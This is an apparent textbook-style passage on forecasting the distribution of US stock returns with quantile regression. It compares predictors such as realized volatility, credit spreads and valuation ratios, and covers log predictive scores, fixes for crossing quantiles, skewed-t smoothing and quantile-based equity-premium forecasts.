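In the fullest test, Crump and colleagues forecast the return on the whole US stock market with 15 predictors, one at a time, on data from 1926 to 2021. Thirteen are standard variables from Goyal and Welch's collection. The other two are quarterly realized volatility for the whole market and for financial stocks such as banks. They use the latter as a rough gauge of strain among lenders.

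Crump and colleagues tested whether chance could produce the pattern from the previous section, in which financial-sector volatility had steep slopes in the tails and flat ones at the mean and median. They simulated many histories in which returns are normal and the predictor has the same slope at every quantile, then ran the quantile regressions on each one. The tail slopes estimated from the real data lay far outside the simulated range, while the mean and median slopes lay inside it. At a one-year horizon, high volatility was associated mainly with a lower left tail.

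To test the forecasts on new data, they fitted each model to the first 20 years and refitted it every quarter, which produced 300 forecasts from 1947 to 2021. For each quarter they estimated the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles and drew a smooth distribution through them, as the next section explains. The benchmark was a distribution fitted to all past returns, with no predictor.

Adding financial-sector volatility as a predictor improved one-quarter-ahead forecasts of the distribution of returns but worsened forecasts of their mean. The benchmark's average squared error was 1,065 with returns in annualised percent, which is a typical miss of about 33 points, or 8 points over the quarter itself. Adding volatility raised the squared error by 31 (standard error 20), for an out-of-sample $R^2$ of −2.9%. But it also raised the log predictive score, for which higher is better, by 0.079 (standard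 error 0.024).

### What the log predictive score rewards

The log predictive score is the average logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the return that then occurred. If $f_t$ is the density forecast made at time $t$, the score over $n$ forecasts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log f_t(r_{t+1}).$$

A forecast scores well if it put a lot of probability near the actual return. For a normal forecast with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score for one return $r$ is

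$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi) - \log\sigma - \frac{(r-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The term $-\log\sigma$ penalises wide forecasts. The last term penalises misses, but less heavily when the forecast is wide. A forecaster with no special knowledge of the mean can therefore raise the score by knowing when $\sigma$ is small and when it is large.

In the market from the previous section, the mean return is 0.6% every month, and the standard deviation is 3% in calm months and 8% in volatile ones. One forecaster knows which kind of month is coming, while the other always forecasts a normal distribution with the overall standard deviation, 6.04%.

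| Month | Return | Density from informed forecast | Density from constant forecast | Difference in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1% | 0.132 | 0.066 | +0.69 |
| Calm | −6% | 0.012 | 0.036 | −1.12 |
| Volatile | 1% | 0.050 | 0.066 | −0.28 |
| Volatile | −14% | 0.009 | 0.004 | +0.97 |

The informed forecaster loses badly when the market falls 6% in a calm month, but that is rare. Averaged over all possible returns, the informed forecaster gains 0.32 in a calm month and 0.10 in a volatile one, so about three quarters of the total gain comes from calm months.

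Crump and colleagues found much the same in the real data. In their quarterly scores, the volatility forecast's advantage was spread over the decades and did not depend on a few outliers. The two forecasts gave similar densities for returns in the far tails. Most of the gain came from quiet periods, when the volatility forecast concentrated more probability near the centre. They also note that large misses tend to follow high volatility, when the forecast is already wide and so is penalised less for them.

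A gain of 0.079 means the density at the actual return was, as a geometric average, about 8% higher. This gain is well below the 0.21 in the example, where the forecaster knows the state exactly.

The benchmark ignores volatility, so beating it shows that volatility forecasts the spread of returns, but it doesn't show that quantile regression beats a GARCH model. The log score also measures accuracy across the whole distribution, so a predictor with an excellent score could be much less useful to someone who needs only the 5% quantile.

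### Credit spreads and the rest of the field

The default yield spread is the yield on BAA-rated corporate bonds minus the yield on safer AAA-rated ones. It widens when lenders worry about companies failing to repay. In the tests by Crump and colleagues, it did nearly as well as volatility on the log score. The table shows the change from the benchmark for a selection of their predictors, with standard errors in brackets. Improvements are negative in the squared-error column and positive in the log-score columns.

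| Predictor | Squared error, one quarter | Log score, one quarter | Log score, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial-sector volatility | +31.3 (20.2) | +0.079 (0.024) | +0.075 (0.030) |
| Market volatility | +4.8 (10.1) | +0.081 (0.024) | +0.060 (0.022) |
| Default yield spread | +18.3 (7.8) | +0.073 (0.031) | +0.058 (0.034) |
| Net share issuance | +20.3 (18.9) | +0.002 (0.018) | −0.076 (0.111) |
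| Inflation | −0.5 (1.0) | −0.004 (0.016) | −0.012 (0.013) |
| Treasury bill rate | +11.0 (8.3) | −0.124 (0.079) | −0.428 (0.372) |
| Dividend-price ratio | −5.8 (12.1) | −1.315 (1.116) | −2.329 (1.456) |

Only the first four of the 15 predictors raised the one-quarter log score, and the gain from net share issuance was negligible. Five of the 15 beat the benchmark on squared error one quarter ahead, the best by 0.7%, but each gain was smaller than its standard error.

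The dividend-price ratio slightly improved the mean forecast but made the log score much worse. The score has no lower limit, so a single return where the forecast density was almost zero can outweigh decades of small gains. The standard error is nearly as large as the loss, which suggests that a few such quarters caused most of the loss.

In the full sample, Crump and colleagues found some sign that the default yield spread shifts the location of returns as well as their dispersion. On new data it made the mean forecast worse by more than two standard errors, so its effect on location was either unstable or too small to use.

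### Predictors that only shift the distribution

Thomas Pedersen reached a different conclusion about most of the same variables in *Predictable return distributions*, a 2010 working paper that the *Journal of Forecasting* published in 2015. He regressed monthly excess returns on the S&P 500 from May 1941 to December 2008 on nine predictors, one at a time, at 11 quantile levels. The table gives the slopes for five of the predictors, in bold where the t-statistic is above 1.96 in absolute value. The last column gives the p-value of a test that a predictor's slopes are equal at all levels, where a small value is evidence that they differ.

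| Predictor | 5% | 50% | 95% | Mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock variance | **−6.22** | −1.03 | 3.34 | **−1.07** | 0.015 |
| Default yield spread | −0.74 | 0.15 | **2.32** | 0.19 | 0.468 |
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.36 | **0.23** | 0.26 | **0.30** | 0.776 |
| Inflation | −1.60 | **−1.42** | −0.65 | **−1.13** | 0.526 |
| Treasury bill rate | −0.15 | **−0.18** | 0.02 | **−0.11** | 0.904 |

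If the typical daily move doubles from 1% to 2% over 21 trading days, stock variance (here the month's sum of squared daily returns) rises from 0.0021 to 0.0084. By these slopes, the 5% quantile of the next month's return falls by 3.9 percentage points, the median falls by 0.6 and the 95% quantile rises by 2.1. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for stock variance in 2026.

For the other eight predictors, the test could not reject equal slopes across quantiles, and Pedersen concluded that they mainly shift the whole return distribution up or down. The clearest case is the dividend-price ratio, where a rise of one percentage point goes with a rise of 0.2 to 0.4 points in nearly every quantile of the next month's return. Its t-statistics may be too large because the ratio changes slowly, a problem that the tests of Maynard and colleagues address.

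Pedersen also compared the predictors out of sample, using 468 monthly forecasts from 1970 to 2008. Each predictor's pinball loss at the 5%, 50% and 95% levels was compared with that of a benchmark, the quantile of past returns. No predictor beat the benchmark significantly at any level. Stock variance had the lowest loss at the 5% level, with a t-statistic of 1.48 against the benchmark. Inflation was the only predictor with a lower loss than the benchmark at the median, with a t-statistic of 1.68, and the default yield spread was the only one at the 95% level, by a trivial amount.

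### The upper tail

*Is the Distribution of Stock Returns Predictable?* (2008) was the first study to use quantile regression to test whether economic variables forecast the whole return distribution. Cenesizoglu and Timmermann found that the centre is hard to forecast and that most of the predictability lies in the upper tail. Pedersen, however, finds little besides shifts of the whole distribution, while Crump and colleagues find that both tails move and the centre doesn't.

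Much of the conflict with Pedersen comes from the choice of predictors. Only one of the nine predictors measures volatility, and for that one Pedersen agrees with Crump and colleagues about the tails. In both studies, the default yield spread has a negative slope in the lower tail and a positive slope in the upper tail. The test for equal slopes did not detect a difference (p = 0.468), but it compares 11 noisy estimates at once, so the slopes may still differ.

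The samples also differ. Pedersen's data begin in 1941, after the Great Depression, and end in 2008, during the next comparable crisis. Crump and colleagues' data cover both crises in full. They also tried discarding data more than 20 years old, which did not improve the forecasts. They suggest that a model may need to have seen an earlier financial crisis before it can forecast the downside. The usual advice for mean forecasts is the opposite, since old data may mislead if the relation between predictors and returns has changed.

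The upper-tail result is probably due in part to more precise estimates there. Monthly index returns have a longer left tail than right tail, so observations are sparser around the low quantiles and slope estimates are noisier. In Pedersen's regressions, the standard error for the dividend-price ratio is about 0.20 at the 10% quantile and 0.12 at the 90% quantile, and for stock variance it is about 2.2 and 1.5. An effect of the same size is therefore easier to detect in the upper tail.

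The results may also differ because the models do. Cenesizoglu and Timmermann included the previous month's quantile and the absolute size of the previous month's return among their predictors. Both track volatility, so their results measure only what the economic variables add to recent volatility. Pedersen left these two terms out, and Crump and colleagues used volatility itself as the predictor. All three sets of results would be compatible if recent volatility already explains most of what is predictable in the lower tail, leaving the economic variables more to add in the upper one, though this is a guess.

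### What the forecasts were worth to an investor

Cenesizoglu and Timmermann reported economic gains from using quantile forecasts to choose portfolios. Pedersen's results for stocks were negative. In Pedersen's test, a hypothetical investor decided each month from 1970 to 2008 how to divide money between stocks and Treasury bills, without borrowing or selling short. In one version, the investor used the fitted quantiles as the distribution of next month's return. In the other, the investor assumed lognormal returns and forecast only the mean, estimating the variance from all past data.

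Pedersen compared the lognormal and quantile versions by their certainty equivalent, the safe return the investor would value as highly as the risky strategy. The lognormal version's was higher in almost every case, by up to nearly three percentage points a year. With stock variance as the predictor and a risk-aversion coefficient of five, it was 6.39% a year, against 4.99% for the quantile version.

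However, the quantile version also lost when neither version used a predictor, by 4.09% to 6.02%, so the predictors don't explain the loss. In fact, stock variance added 0.9 points a year to the quantile version. The loss more likely came from the way Pedersen turned quantiles into a distribution, which put all of the worst 5% of outcomes exactly at the 5% quantile. The investor therefore acted as if returns could not fall below that quantile.

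For five-year Treasury bonds, the quantile version usually did better, by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. Seven of the nine predictors had significantly different slopes across the quantiles of bond returns, so there was more variation for quantile forecasts to capture.

### High valuations and large losses over one to two years

Over a month, valuation ratios predict a similar small shift across the whole distribution of returns. Over a year or two, they may also predict changes in its shape. Giordani and Halling, in *Valuation ratios and shape predictability in the distribution of stock returns*, used the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), the price divided by average earnings over the past ten years, to predict US returns over 12 and 24 months on data from 1881 to 2014. Returns over the following year averaged 16.2% and were roughly symmetric after months when CAPE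 was in the lowest quarter of the sample, but averaged 3.9% with a long left tail after months when it was in the highest quarter.

They fitted a fat-tailed distribution instead of using quantile regression. A single parameter $\gamma$ controls the distribution's asymmetry: $\gamma^2$ is the ratio of the probability above the most likely return to the probability below it, and $\log\gamma$ is linear in the valuation ratio. With constant asymmetry, they estimate $\log\gamma$ at −0.316, so $\gamma^2 = e^{-0.632} = 0.53$ and 65% of the probability lies below the most likely return. When the asymmetry can vary, each one-standard-deviation rise in the valuation ratio lowers $\log\gamma$ by 0.175, which multiplies $\gamma^2$ by 0.70.

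*Up the stairs, down the elevator*, the earlier version of Giordani and Halling's study, gives the implied distributions of 12-month returns. The probability of a return below the most likely one is 47% at low valuations and nearly 80% at high valuations. At high valuations, the 1% quantile is a loss of 51%, compared with 36% in a symmetric model. At low valuations, it is a loss of about 21%, compared with 24% in the symmetric model.

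The most likely return hardly changes with valuation and stays positive. An investor who sells because prices are high will therefore often watch the market rise for another year, even if the forecast of a fatter left tail is correct. A bubble that either keeps growing or bursts would produce this pattern, although Giordani and Halling do not treat their result as evidence that bubbles exist.

The evidence is weaker than the long sample suggests, because overlapping 12-month returns share most of their data and only about 33 of the 134 years fall in the quarter with the highest valuations. A 1% quantile is therefore an extrapolation from the fitted curve. It is also hard to tell whether high valuations lower the whole distribution or lengthen its left tail, because the estimates of the two effects have a correlation of about 0.9. Giordani and Halling assumed that only the shape changes, and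 the usual statistical criteria did not reject this assumption.

On new data, their model beat versions with a symmetric or constant shape but not a benchmark with no predictors. Its relative performance worsened in the 1990s and the decade to 2014, when valuations were high and the large fall it signaled did not come at the forecast horizon. Crump and colleagues found some support for using the dividend-price ratio at longer horizons. It scored very poorly on its own, but when they combined predictors with weights chosen for the best log score, it received some weight at four quarters, though not consistently at one.

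### Tail-risk measures

Chevapatrakul and colleagues used a measure of tail risk that Kelly and Jiang built from the worst daily returns of individual stocks. For each month, Kelly and Jiang pooled the daily returns of all stocks, found the 5% quantile $u$, and averaged $\log(R/u)$ over every return $R$ below $u$. If $u$ is −5% and the returns below it are −6%, −8% and −12%, the logs are 0.18, 0.47 and 0.88, and the measure is 0.51. A higher number means that returns below the threshold tend to lie further below it.

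In regressions using monthly market returns from 1973 to 2015, only the lower quantiles respond to tail risk. When tail risk is one standard deviation higher, the 5% quantile of the next month's return is 1.7 points higher and the 20% quantile is 0.9 points higher. For the return in the single month twelve months ahead, the 5% quantile is still 1.1 points higher.

The positive slope at the 5% quantile is surprising, because it means that large losses were less likely after months with high measured tail risk. Chevapatrakul and colleagues interpret the slopes as a premium that investors demand in bad times, and annualise the 1.7 points to about 20% a year. But a slope at the 5% quantile doesn't measure the average return in bad months, and multiplying it by 12 has no clear meaning. The average effect is the mean slope of 0.4 points a month.

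A simpler explanation may be that the measure partly reflects low volatility. If every stock's returns double in size, the threshold doubles too, and the logs do not change. So the measure can rise in a quiet month and fall in a turbulent one. When Chevapatrakul and colleagues added stock variance to the regression for the S&P 500, the tail-risk slope was no longer significant. It remained significant for the broader market index, and it also remained significant when they added every other predictor they tried.

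### Past returns

Yesterday's return has almost no effect on the median of today's, but it moves the tails. Baur, Dimpfl and Jung (2011), in *Stock Return Autocorrelations Revisited*, regressed the returns of 600 European stocks from 1987 to 2009 on their previous returns. With daily data, the average slope was 0.089 at the 2% quantile, −0.001 at the median and −0.023 at the 98% quantile. After a fall of 5%, the next day's 2% quantile is therefore about 0.45 points lower than after a day with no price change, and the 98% quantile is about 0.11 points higher. After a gain of 5%, the 2% quantile is higher and the 98% quantile lower by the same amounts. The pattern was similar for weekly and monthly returns and for the index of all 600 stocks.

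Baur and colleagues suggest that investors underreact to news in bad states and overreact in good ones. The slopes also fit the familiar fact that volatility rises more after falls than after gains. They tried to rule out volatility by simulating a GARCH model, and found no such pattern. But in that model, gains and losses of equal size raise volatility equally, so a linear quantile regression on yesterday's return would have no slope in either tail. A model in which losses raise volatility more would produce positive slopes at low quantiles and negative slopes at high ones, as in their data. When they estimated separate slopes for gains and losses, both widened the distribution, and losses had the stronger effect.

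*Stock return distribution and predictability* computes the quantiles of daily Dow Jones index returns for each calendar year from 1896 to 2014. The 75% quantile in one year forecasts most of the next year's quantiles, but not the median. This remains true after controlling for the previous year's mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. The 75% quantile may be a steadier measure of volatility than variance, because a few extreme days can dominate the variance but barely affect a quartile.

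### Picking a predictor for each quantile

Realized volatility is the first predictor to try for the 5% and 95% quantiles at horizons of a month to a quarter. Market volatility and financial-sector volatility gave nearly identical log scores on their own, but the weight in the best combination went to the financial-sector measure. The default yield spread is a sensible second predictor, especially for the upper tail, where Pedersen found its only significant slope. At one or two years, a valuation ratio is worth testing alongside volatility for the lower tail.

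The past median should be the default forecast of the median. Dividend-price ratios, interest rates and inflation significantly predict the median in Pedersen's full sample, but only inflation gave better forecasts than the past median on new data, and the improvement was not significant. Evidence that a variable predicts the tails does not justify using it to forecast the median.

Any other candidate predictor should go into a regression together with realized volatility. If its tail slopes then vanish, as the tail-risk slope did for the S&P 500, it was probably standing in for volatility. The sign of the slope also matters, because a predictor of large losses should have a negative slope at the 5% quantile. If that slope is positive and has a large t-statistic, high values of the predictor forecast a milder left tail.

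The sample should include at least one severe crisis, even an old one. Someone who needs a single quantile should compare predictors by the pinball loss at that level, and use the log score to choose a forecast of the whole distribution. The choice of measure matters for stock variance. Market volatility improved the log score by more than three standard errors, while Pedersen's gain from stock variance at the 5% quantile was only about one and a half standard errors.

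When several predictors are useful, combining them is safer than picking one, but equal weights are a poor choice for forecasting the whole distribution. Crump and colleagues raised the one-quarter-ahead log score by 0.026 with an equal-weighted combination of all 15 forecasts, and by 0.054 with weights based on past scores. Equal weights did better for point forecasts. One of the methods in Meligkotsidou et al. combines the predictors separately at each quantile level, so volatility can get most of the weight in the tails without adding noise to the median forecast.

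## Fitting the quantiles and joining them into one distribution

Once the predictors are chosen, the work of producing a forecast runs in this order:

1. Pair each month's predictors with the return that came afterwards.
2. Choose the forecast horizon and the quantile levels.
3. Decide how much past data each fit will use.
4. Fit one line for each quantile level.
5. Put the forecasts back in order if any lines cross.
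6. Join the quantiles into one distribution, or average them into a forecast of the mean.

The shortage of data in the tails affects nearly every step.

### Dates, horizons and windows

A forecast of February's return can use only what was public at the end of January. The US consumer price index for January comes out in mid-February, so the latest inflation figure on 31 January is December's. Pairing January's inflation with February's return would give the model information that no investor had. Data revisions cause a milder version of the same problem. Crump and colleagues used current data rather than the figures first published, but they expect little revision in the predictors that worked best.

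Longer horizons require more care with dates. Suppose a forecaster at the end of December 2020 wants to forecast the next 12 months. The last usable pair is the predictor from December 2019 and the return over 2020. The predictor from June 2020 can't be used in fitting until June 2021, when its 12-month return is complete.

Longer horizons also leave fewer returns to fit. Fifty years contain 600 monthly returns but only 200 quarterly and 50 annual ones, so about 30, 10 and 2.5 returns respectively lie below the 5% quantile. Overlapping annual returns add rows but little information.

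The quantile levels to fit depend on how the forecast will be used. A bank that reports a 5% Value-at-Risk needs the 5% level, while someone who wants the whole distribution needs several levels spread across it. Crump and colleagues fit four levels. *A Quantile Regression Approach to Equity Premium Prediction* (Meligkotsidou, Panopoulou and colleagues, 2014) fits up to 19, from 5% to 95% in steps of five points.

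An expanding window uses all data up to the forecast date, and a rolling window uses only the most recent stretch, such as 20 years. A rolling window adapts if the relation between predictors and returns has changed, but 20 years of monthly data include only 12 returns below the 5% quantile. An expanding window also has few tail returns at first. Crump and colleagues made their first forecast from 80 quarters, with about four returns below the 5% quantile, and had about 19 by 2021. Discarding old data did not help them, so an expanding window is the sensible default for monthly or quarterly tails. With daily data, which are more plentiful, risk managers often prefer recursive models, in which today's quantile depends on yesterday's.

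### The fit as a linear programme

A linear programme minimises a linear cost subject to linear constraints, and computers can solve one exactly. Pinball loss has a kink at zero, but splitting each residual into two parts makes the cost linear. Let $u_t^+$ be the distance by which a return lies above the line and $u_t^-$ the distance by which it lies below. The fit is then

$$\min_{a,\,b,\,u^+,\,u^-}\ \sum_t \bigl[\tau\,u_t^+ + (1-\tau)\,u_t^-\bigr]$$

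$$\text{subject to}\quad r_{t+1} = a + b\,x_t + u_t^+ - u_t^-,\qquad u_t^+ \ge 0,\quad u_t^- \ge 0.$$

The constraints allow both parts to be positive, but at the minimum at least one of them is zero. If both were positive, lowering them by the same amount would still satisfy the equation and would reduce the objective by $\tau + (1-\tau) = 1$ per unit.

The best line passes through at least as many data points as it has coefficients. If a line touches no point, shifting it up or down changes the loss at a constant rate until it meets one, so at least one direction doesn't raise the loss. Once the line has shifted that way to a point, pivoting it around that point also changes the loss at a constant rate until it meets a second point, and again at least one direction doesn't raise the loss. So some line through two points is at least as good as any other line. With three coefficients, the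 same argument gives three points.

For example, suppose that volatility in five months was 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and that the returns in the months that followed were 1, −1, 3, −5 and 6. Only ten lines pass through two of these points. At $\tau = 0.25$, the best is the line through the second and fourth points, $3 - 1.33x$, with a total loss of 4.92. The next best, through the first and fourth, has a loss of 5.13. The best line would be the same if the last return were 20 instead of 6.

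The same kind of shift gives the counting rule from the first section. At most $n\tau$ returns lie strictly below the line and at least $n\tau$ lie on or below it, because otherwise moving the line slightly down or up would reduce the loss. In the five-month example, $n\tau$ is 1.25, and no returns lie below the line while two lie on it.

### How little data the tails contain

In 600 months, only about 30 returns lie below the 5% quantile and 6 below the 1% quantile. The standard error of an estimated quantile, with no predictor and independent returns, is approximately

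$$\text{se}(\hat q_\tau) \approx \frac{1}{f(q_\tau)}\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}},$$

where $f(q_\tau)$ is the probability density of returns at the quantile. The formula comes from a count. By chance, the number of returns below the true 5% quantile varies around 30 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{600 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}$, or 5.3. If returns are normal with a volatility of 4.5%, there are about 13.8 returns per percentage point of return in that region. A miscount of 5.3 returns therefore moves the estimate by 5.3/13.8 = 0.39 points. Around the 1% quantile there are only 3.6 returns per point, so a miscount of 2.4 returns moves the estimate by 0.69 points.

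The table also gives the standard errors for a fat-tailed distribution with the same volatility, a Student t-distribution with four degrees of freedom.

| Target | Returns below it in 600 months | Standard error, normal returns | Standard error, fat-tailed returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | – | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | 300 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 25% quantile | 150 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 5% quantile | 30 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
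| 1% quantile | 6 | 0.69 | 1.49 |

Fat tails make the estimated median slightly more precise than the estimated mean, but they more than double the standard error of the 1% quantile. Shortening the window to 240 months also raises the standard error of the 5% quantile, from 0.39 to 0.61 with normal returns.

If a predictor shifts the whole distribution up or down, the standard error of its slope, per standard deviation of the predictor, equals the figure in the table. An effect that lowers the 5% quantile by half a point would be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero with 50 years of data. Crump and colleagues note that uncertainty grows towards the tails but not dramatically, because quantile regression uses all of the data. That is true, but a return far above the 5% line adds little information beyond the fact that it is above the line.

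### Beyond the data's reach

At the 0.1% level, 600 months contain less than one expected return, and the regression can't estimate anything useful. Extreme value methods replace the missing data with an assumption about the shape of the tail. For many fat-tailed distributions, the far tail approximately follows a power law. If $L_\tau$ is the loss at quantile level $\tau$, a more extreme loss at level $\tau'$ is then

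$$L_{\tau'} = L_\tau\,(\tau/\tau')^{\xi},$$

where a larger $\xi$ means a fatter tail. The Kelly and Jiang tail-risk measure described earlier is an estimate of $\xi$.

If the 5% quantile is a loss of 7.4% and $\xi$ is 0.3, the loss at 1% is $7.4 \times 5^{0.3}$, or 12.0%, and at 0.1% it is $7.4 \times 50^{0.3}$, or 23.9%. But $\xi$ is estimated from the same 30 returns, and its standard error is about $0.3/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.055. Moving $\xi$ two standard errors either way gives a range of 10.1% to 14.3% for the loss at 1%, and 15.6% to 36.8% at 0.1%. A forecaster can let the 5% quantile vary with volatility and keep $\xi$ constant, which avoids estimating a separate slope where there are almost no data.

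### When quantile forecasts cross

Fitting each quantile separately can produce impossible forecasts. Suppose the fitted 5% line is $-2.0 - 1.2x$ and the 10% line is $-0.2 - 1.4x$, where $x$ is volatility. At a volatility of 4, the forecasts are −6.8% and −5.8%, in the right order. At a volatility of 12, they are −16.4% and −17.0%. These imply a 10% chance of a return below −17.0% but only a 5% chance of one below −16.4%, even though every return below −17.0% is also below −16.4%.

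Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, but this is a problem only if they cross at values the predictor can take. In the invented volatility example from the first section, the 5% and 50% lines cross at a volatility of −1.2, which can never occur. Crossing is most likely between neighbouring levels, whose true quantiles are close together, and at extreme predictor values, such as those in a market crisis, where a small error in the slope has the largest effect.

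*Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) repairs crossing by computing the forecasts on a fine grid of levels, sorting them from lowest to highest, and reassigning them to the levels in that order. In the example, −17.0% becomes the 5% forecast and −16.4% becomes the 10% forecast.

They prove that sorting never moves the estimated curve further from the true one. The proof for two levels and squared errors takes one line. Let the crossed forecasts be $a$ at the lower level and $b$ at the higher, with $a > b$, and let the true quantiles be $s < t$. The total squared error before sorting, minus the total after, is

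$$(a-s)^2 + (b-t)^2 - (b-s)^2 - (a-t)^2 = 2(a-b)(t-s) > 0.$$

If the true quantiles are −18.0% and −14.5%, sorting reduces the total from 8.81 to 4.61. Sorting more than two forecasts is a series of such swaps, so the argument holds for any number of levels, whatever the sample size and however the forecaster obtained the estimates. In large samples with a correct model, sorting leaves the standard errors unchanged.

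However, Chernozhukov and colleagues treat crossing that persists in large samples as an obvious sign that the model is wrong. True quantiles never cross, so if the best-fitting lines do, the true quantiles must be curved. They recommend adding terms such as the square of the predictor until the fitted quantiles stay in order over the range of the data. In the volatility example, sorting would hide this error without fixing its cause.

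Another repair, isotonization, replaces out-of-order neighbours with their average, so both forecasts above would become −16.7%, with a total squared error of 6.53. Sorting significantly outperformed isotonization in a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues. They explain that isotonization suits nearly flat functions, whereas quantiles usually rise steeply with the level.

Koenker and Ng proposed fitting all the levels jointly in 2005. Their method minimises the sum of the pinball losses subject to the constraint that no line falls below the one for the next lower level. With one predictor, imposing the constraint at the predictor's lowest and highest values in the data is enough, because two straight lines in the right order at both ends are in order everywhere between. The problem remains a linear programme. Joint fitting changes the coefficients, while sorting changes only the forecasts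 at each predictor value. But the lines can still cross if volatility moves outside its range in the data.

### A smooth distribution from four quantiles

Four quantiles don't determine the probability of each return between or beyond them. Joining them badly can be costly, as it was for the hypothetical investor in Pedersen's test. Crump and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve using a method Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone developed to forecast GDP growth. That work started a literature on "growth-at-risk", the lower tail of future growth. Isler (2025) notes in *Words Matter* that the International Monetary Fund uses the approach to monitor risk.

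The curve is a skewed t-distribution, with density

$$f(y) = \frac{2}{\sigma}\; g(z;\nu)\; G\!\left(\alpha z\sqrt{\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}};\ \nu+1\right), \qquad z = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $g$ and $G$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the Student t-distribution. $\mu$ sets the location, $\sigma$ the scale, $\alpha$ the asymmetry and $\nu$ the thickness of the tails. A smaller $\nu$ gives fatter tails. If $\alpha$ is zero, $G$ equals one half everywhere and the curve is an ordinary t-distribution. If $\alpha$ is negative, $G$ is above one half for returns below $\mu$ and below one half for returns above $\mu$, which shifts probability to the left.

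For each forecast date, the forecaster picks the four parameters that minimise

$$\sum_{p\,\in\,\{0.05,\,0.25,\,0.75,\,0.95\}} \bigl(\hat Q_p - F^{-1}(p;\mu,\sigma,\alpha,\nu)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat Q_p$ is the quantile forecast from the regression and $F^{-1}$ is the matching quantile of the curve. Four quantiles are just enough to determine four parameters.

Suppose, for example, that the regressions give −6.2%, −1.8%, 3.0% and 7.4%. The inner and outer pairs are both centred on 0.6%, so there is no skew and $\mu$ is 0.6%. The outer pair is 13.6 points apart and the inner pair 4.8, a ratio of 2.83. The ratio is 2.44 for a normal distribution and 2.88 for a t-distribution with $\nu = 4$. With $\nu = 4$ and a scale of 3.2, the curve matches all four forecasts to within rounding. If the outer pair were centred lower than the inner pair, $\alpha$ would be negative.

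The fitted curve has a 1% quantile of −11.4%, compared with −9.0% for a normal distribution with the same 5% and 95% quantiles. Neither number comes directly from a regression. The fitted 1% quantile depends on the ratio of the two spreads, which contains the errors of all four regressions, and on the assumption that the far tail looks like a t-distribution. The method is therefore better suited to estimating densities in the body of the distribution, where Crump and colleagues found most of their gain, than to estimating extreme losses.

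Crump and colleagues considered estimating many quantiles on a fine grid instead, as earlier researchers had, but they would then have had to smooth out estimation noise and fix quantiles that crossed. The skewed t-distribution is smooth and its quantiles are always in order, so fitting it handles both problems. Sorting crossed forecasts first still helps, because otherwise the fitted curve can become a narrow spike between them.

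### Getting back to a mean

The mean of a distribution is the average of its quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1:

$$E[r] = \int_0^1 Q_\tau(r)\,d\tau.$$

A forecaster can therefore approximate the mean with a weighted average of a few quantile forecasts. The simplest is the trimean, which John Tukey proposed in 1977. It gives a weight of 0.25 to the 25% quantile, 0.5 to the median and 0.25 to the 75% quantile. If the forecasts for next quarter are −2.4%, 1.6% and 5.2%, the trimean is

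0.25 × (−2.4) + 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 5.2 = −0.6 + 0.8 + 1.3 = 1.5%.

A five-quantile version uses weights of 0.05, 0.25, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.05 on the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. If the 10% and 90% forecasts are −7.0% and 8.6%, the weighted average is 1.42%.

Averaging quantiles can be more precise than averaging returns. For 600 months of the fat-tailed returns in the table of standard errors, the trimean has a standard error of 0.16 points, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary average. For normal returns, the ordinary average is more precise, with a standard error of 0.18 points compared with 0.20 for the trimean.

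The trimean equals the mean only if the distribution is symmetric. For the ten returns used earlier (−12, −6, −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8), the three quantiles are −3, 0.5 and 3, so the trimean is 0.25, while the mean is −0.3. If −12 becomes −30, the mean falls to −2.1 and the trimean stays the same. Quarterly returns on the S&P 500 are skewed the same way. From 1947 to 2017 their mean excess return was 1.7% and their median about 3%, so an average of central quantiles will tend to overstate the mean.

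### Equity-premium forecasts built from quantiles

Meligkotsidou and colleagues tested this idea on quarterly S&P 500 excess returns from 1947 to 2010. They ran quantile regressions on each of 15 standard predictors separately, using an expanding window. They used the forecasts for 1955 to 1964 to learn how to weight the quantiles and evaluated the forecasts from 1965 to 2010.

The learned weights were those that gave the combined quantile forecast the smallest squared error on past data, subject to limits. In the three-quantile version, the weights on the 25% and 75% quantiles had to lie between 0.2 and 0.4, the weight on the median between 0.4 and 0.6, and the three had to sum to 1. These limits allow more weight on the lower quantile than on the upper one. For example, weights of 0.4 on the 25% quantile, 0.4 on the median and 0.2 on the 75% quantile would reduce the 1.5% forecast in the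 example above to 0.72%. This could correct the plain trimean's tendency to forecast too high, which may largely explain why learned weights did better.

Forecasters can turn each predictor's quantiles into a mean forecast and then average over predictors, or average over predictors at each quantile level and then across levels. With fixed weights and simple averages, the two orders give identical forecasts, but with learned weights they differ. When Meligkotsidou and colleagues averaged over predictors first, the combined forecast beat the past quantile at all 19 levels, which no single predictor did.

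The table gives the out-of-sample $R^2$ against the past average. The last column gives the annual fee that an investor with a risk aversion of three, who holds between 0% and 150% of wealth in stocks, would pay to switch from the past average to the forecast.

| Forecast, averaged over 15 predictors | Out-of-sample $R^2$ | Value to investor, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean regressions | 2.97% | 2.97 |
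| Trimean, fixed weights | 2.39% | 1.87 |
| 19 quantiles, fixed weights | 2.80% | 2.37 |
| Three quantiles, learned weights | 4.06% | 4.25 |

Both fixed-weight versions of quantile regression did worse than averaging ordinary mean regressions. Quantile regression helped only when the weights could change. The learned-weight figure is for the version that averaged over predictors first, the best of those that Meligkotsidou and colleagues tried.

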